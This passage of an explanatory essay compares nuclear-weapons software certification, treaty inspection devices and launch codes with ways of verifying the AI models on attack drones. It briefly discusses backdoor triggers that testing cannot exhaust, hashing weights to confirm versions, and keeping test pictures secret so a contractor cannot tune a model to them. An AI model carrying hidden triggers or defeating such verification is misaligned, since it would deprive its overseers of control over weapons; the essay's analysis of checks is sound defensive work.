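Nuclear critical software, meaning software that can affect a critical signal, must go through certification again after any change. When the Air Force requires a new cross-check analysis, the team must examine every component that exchanges data with the changed software. Moving a program to a different processor or building it with different tools should also lead to a new check, even if the source code stays the same. A similar rule for AI would cover a drone's AI model that an engineer has converted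 for a different chip.

The manual also bars programmes from relying on the developers' automated tests to release frequent updates to nuclear critical software. They can do this for less important software if the weapon's design keeps the two apart. Data may flow from the critical software to the rest of the system, but not back. Every release must also go through automated tests of the connections between the two. The Air Force can order a full check after many small changes, even if the critical software hasn't changed.

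Under a companion manual from the Department of the Air Force, some equipment counts as certified without a separate review, but only while it is unmodified. The safety centre must approve any change to its software that could affect safety.

Separating critical software from other software would be harder on the drone, because its targeting software needs images from the camera and a position from the navigation system. Changes to either could affect which objects the drone attacks, so the programme would have to test the connections carefully or certify the camera and navigation system too.

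### Inspection computers for two states

When one country inspects another's weapons and the two don't fully trust each other, the host fears that the inspector's equipment will record secrets, and the inspector fears that the host's equipment will give false results.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. A model's weights and code give off no such external signal of how the model will behave. An inspector could still hash a weights file to identify its version, but would need a trustworthy computer to read the file.

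Britain and Norway began working on a similar problem with nuclear warheads in 2007. Britain is not allowed to share warhead designs with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, but a Norwegian inspector would want evidence that a sealed container held the right material. Engineers from both countries built an information barrier, a device that takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries substituted radioactive cobalt for a warhead's plutonium.

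Joint design doesn't stop the host from secretly altering the finished device. A common remedy is to build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspector uses one and examines the other nine. The host's best option is to alter a single device, which has a 10% chance of being picked for the measurement. This assumes that the examination would reveal any alteration, which is hard to guarantee with a modern chip.

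In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University proposed using vintage processors for this reason. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its roughly 3,500 transistors are large enough for an inspector to examine under an ordinary microscope. At one transistor per second, that would take about an hour, compared with about 2,500 years for the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. The 6502's makers were also unlikely to have hidden a way to cheat in warhead inspections that nobody was planning at the time.

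Both projects produced working prototypes, but no public record shows either device being used to verify the dismantlement of a real warhead under a treaty. A green light for plutonium wouldn't prove that a container held a complete weapon. Inspectors would also still have to trust the radiation detector and make sure that nobody had swapped the old processor for a modern copy in the same case.

A 6502 can address only 64 KB of memory at a time, so it couldn't usefully run the drone's 50 MB model, but it could hash the file in small pieces. At 1 KB per second, this would take about 14 hours, which might be acceptable for an occasional inspection. The inspector would still need proof that the chip was reading the memory the drone actually uses. No two states seem to have built such a device for AI weights.

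### How far the analogy holds

| Point of comparison | Nuclear weapons | Small AI attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 3,700 warheads in the US stockpile | Hundreds of thousands planned, eventually millions |
| Rate of change | Critical software needs certification after every change | Weights may need to change within days or weeks |
| Custody | Guarded sites and at least two people present | Front-line crews, and sometimes the enemy |
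| Connection | A short code arrives with the order | Jamming may block any message |
| Cost per unit | Millions of dollars | Sometimes less than $1,000 |
| Exhaustive testing | Possible for some small components | Impossible for a recognition model |

Fleet size is more of a problem for codes than for certification, because one certified release can serve the whole fleet. Giving each of a million drones its own code would be a huge administrative job. Sharing one code among every 1,000 drones would be easier to manage, but one leaked code would expose all 1,000.

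Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle, because a slow independent check would always be several releases behind. A drone programme would need a faster check, probably with automated tests, and might have to reserve the most thorough analysis for the parts that rarely change.

Nuclear weapons also spend nearly all their time in guarded places, which stops many attacks on their software before a computer has to detect them. A drone unit can't guard every aircraft this way, and protective hardware that adds little to the price of a missile can cost more than a small drone.

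A launch code needs only a one-way message, so it could suit a drone that keeps radio silence. The crew could also enter the code before take-off, as American bomber crews do with the PALs on their weapons. However, the code wouldn't show which weights the drone was running.

The greatest difference is in testing. A tester could try all 16.8 million possible 24-bit signals in less than five hours at 1,000 per second. The Air Force manual calls for exhaustive testing in one case. If a program moves data around certain memory chips to reduce wear, developers may use it with critical data only after testing every possible combination of addresses. By contrast, testers cannot try every picture a drone might see or every possible backdoor trigger.

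Neither ordinary nuclear software nor a recognition model can be tested on every possible input if it is large, but reviewers can read the software's source code. Under the manual, that code should be intelligible and easy to audit. A recognition model's weights are neither, so a cross-check team couldn't show that the model does what it should "and nothing else". These rules would probably bar such a model from deciding when to send a critical signal.

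### Practices that a drone programme could copy

Refusal by default is easy to apply to loading software. The drone should treat its weights as unverified until a check succeeds, so that a missing result doesn't count as a pass, as it did in the broken script for checking voting machines. The nuclear rules go further and treat a weapon's failure to fire as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. That is a poor assumption for an air-defence battery, because people can die if it fails to fire.

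The manual also suggests placing a small device between the main computer and the weapon's critical functions. The device switches those functions off if it stops receiving regular messages from the computer. Because it does nothing else, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the computer. A drone's weapons lock could use the same design at little cost.

Keeping codes away from the weapon also takes few resources. For example, a unit could receive a new launch code for each mission instead of storing a permanent one with its drones. However, the Minuteman dispute suggests that a programme should check where people really keep the codes.

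Independent checking may be the most useful practice to copy. The team that tests the drone's weights should work for a different organisation from the contractor and build its own set of test pictures. It should report mistakes without showing the contractor which pictures revealed them, so the contractor can't tune the next model to those pictures.
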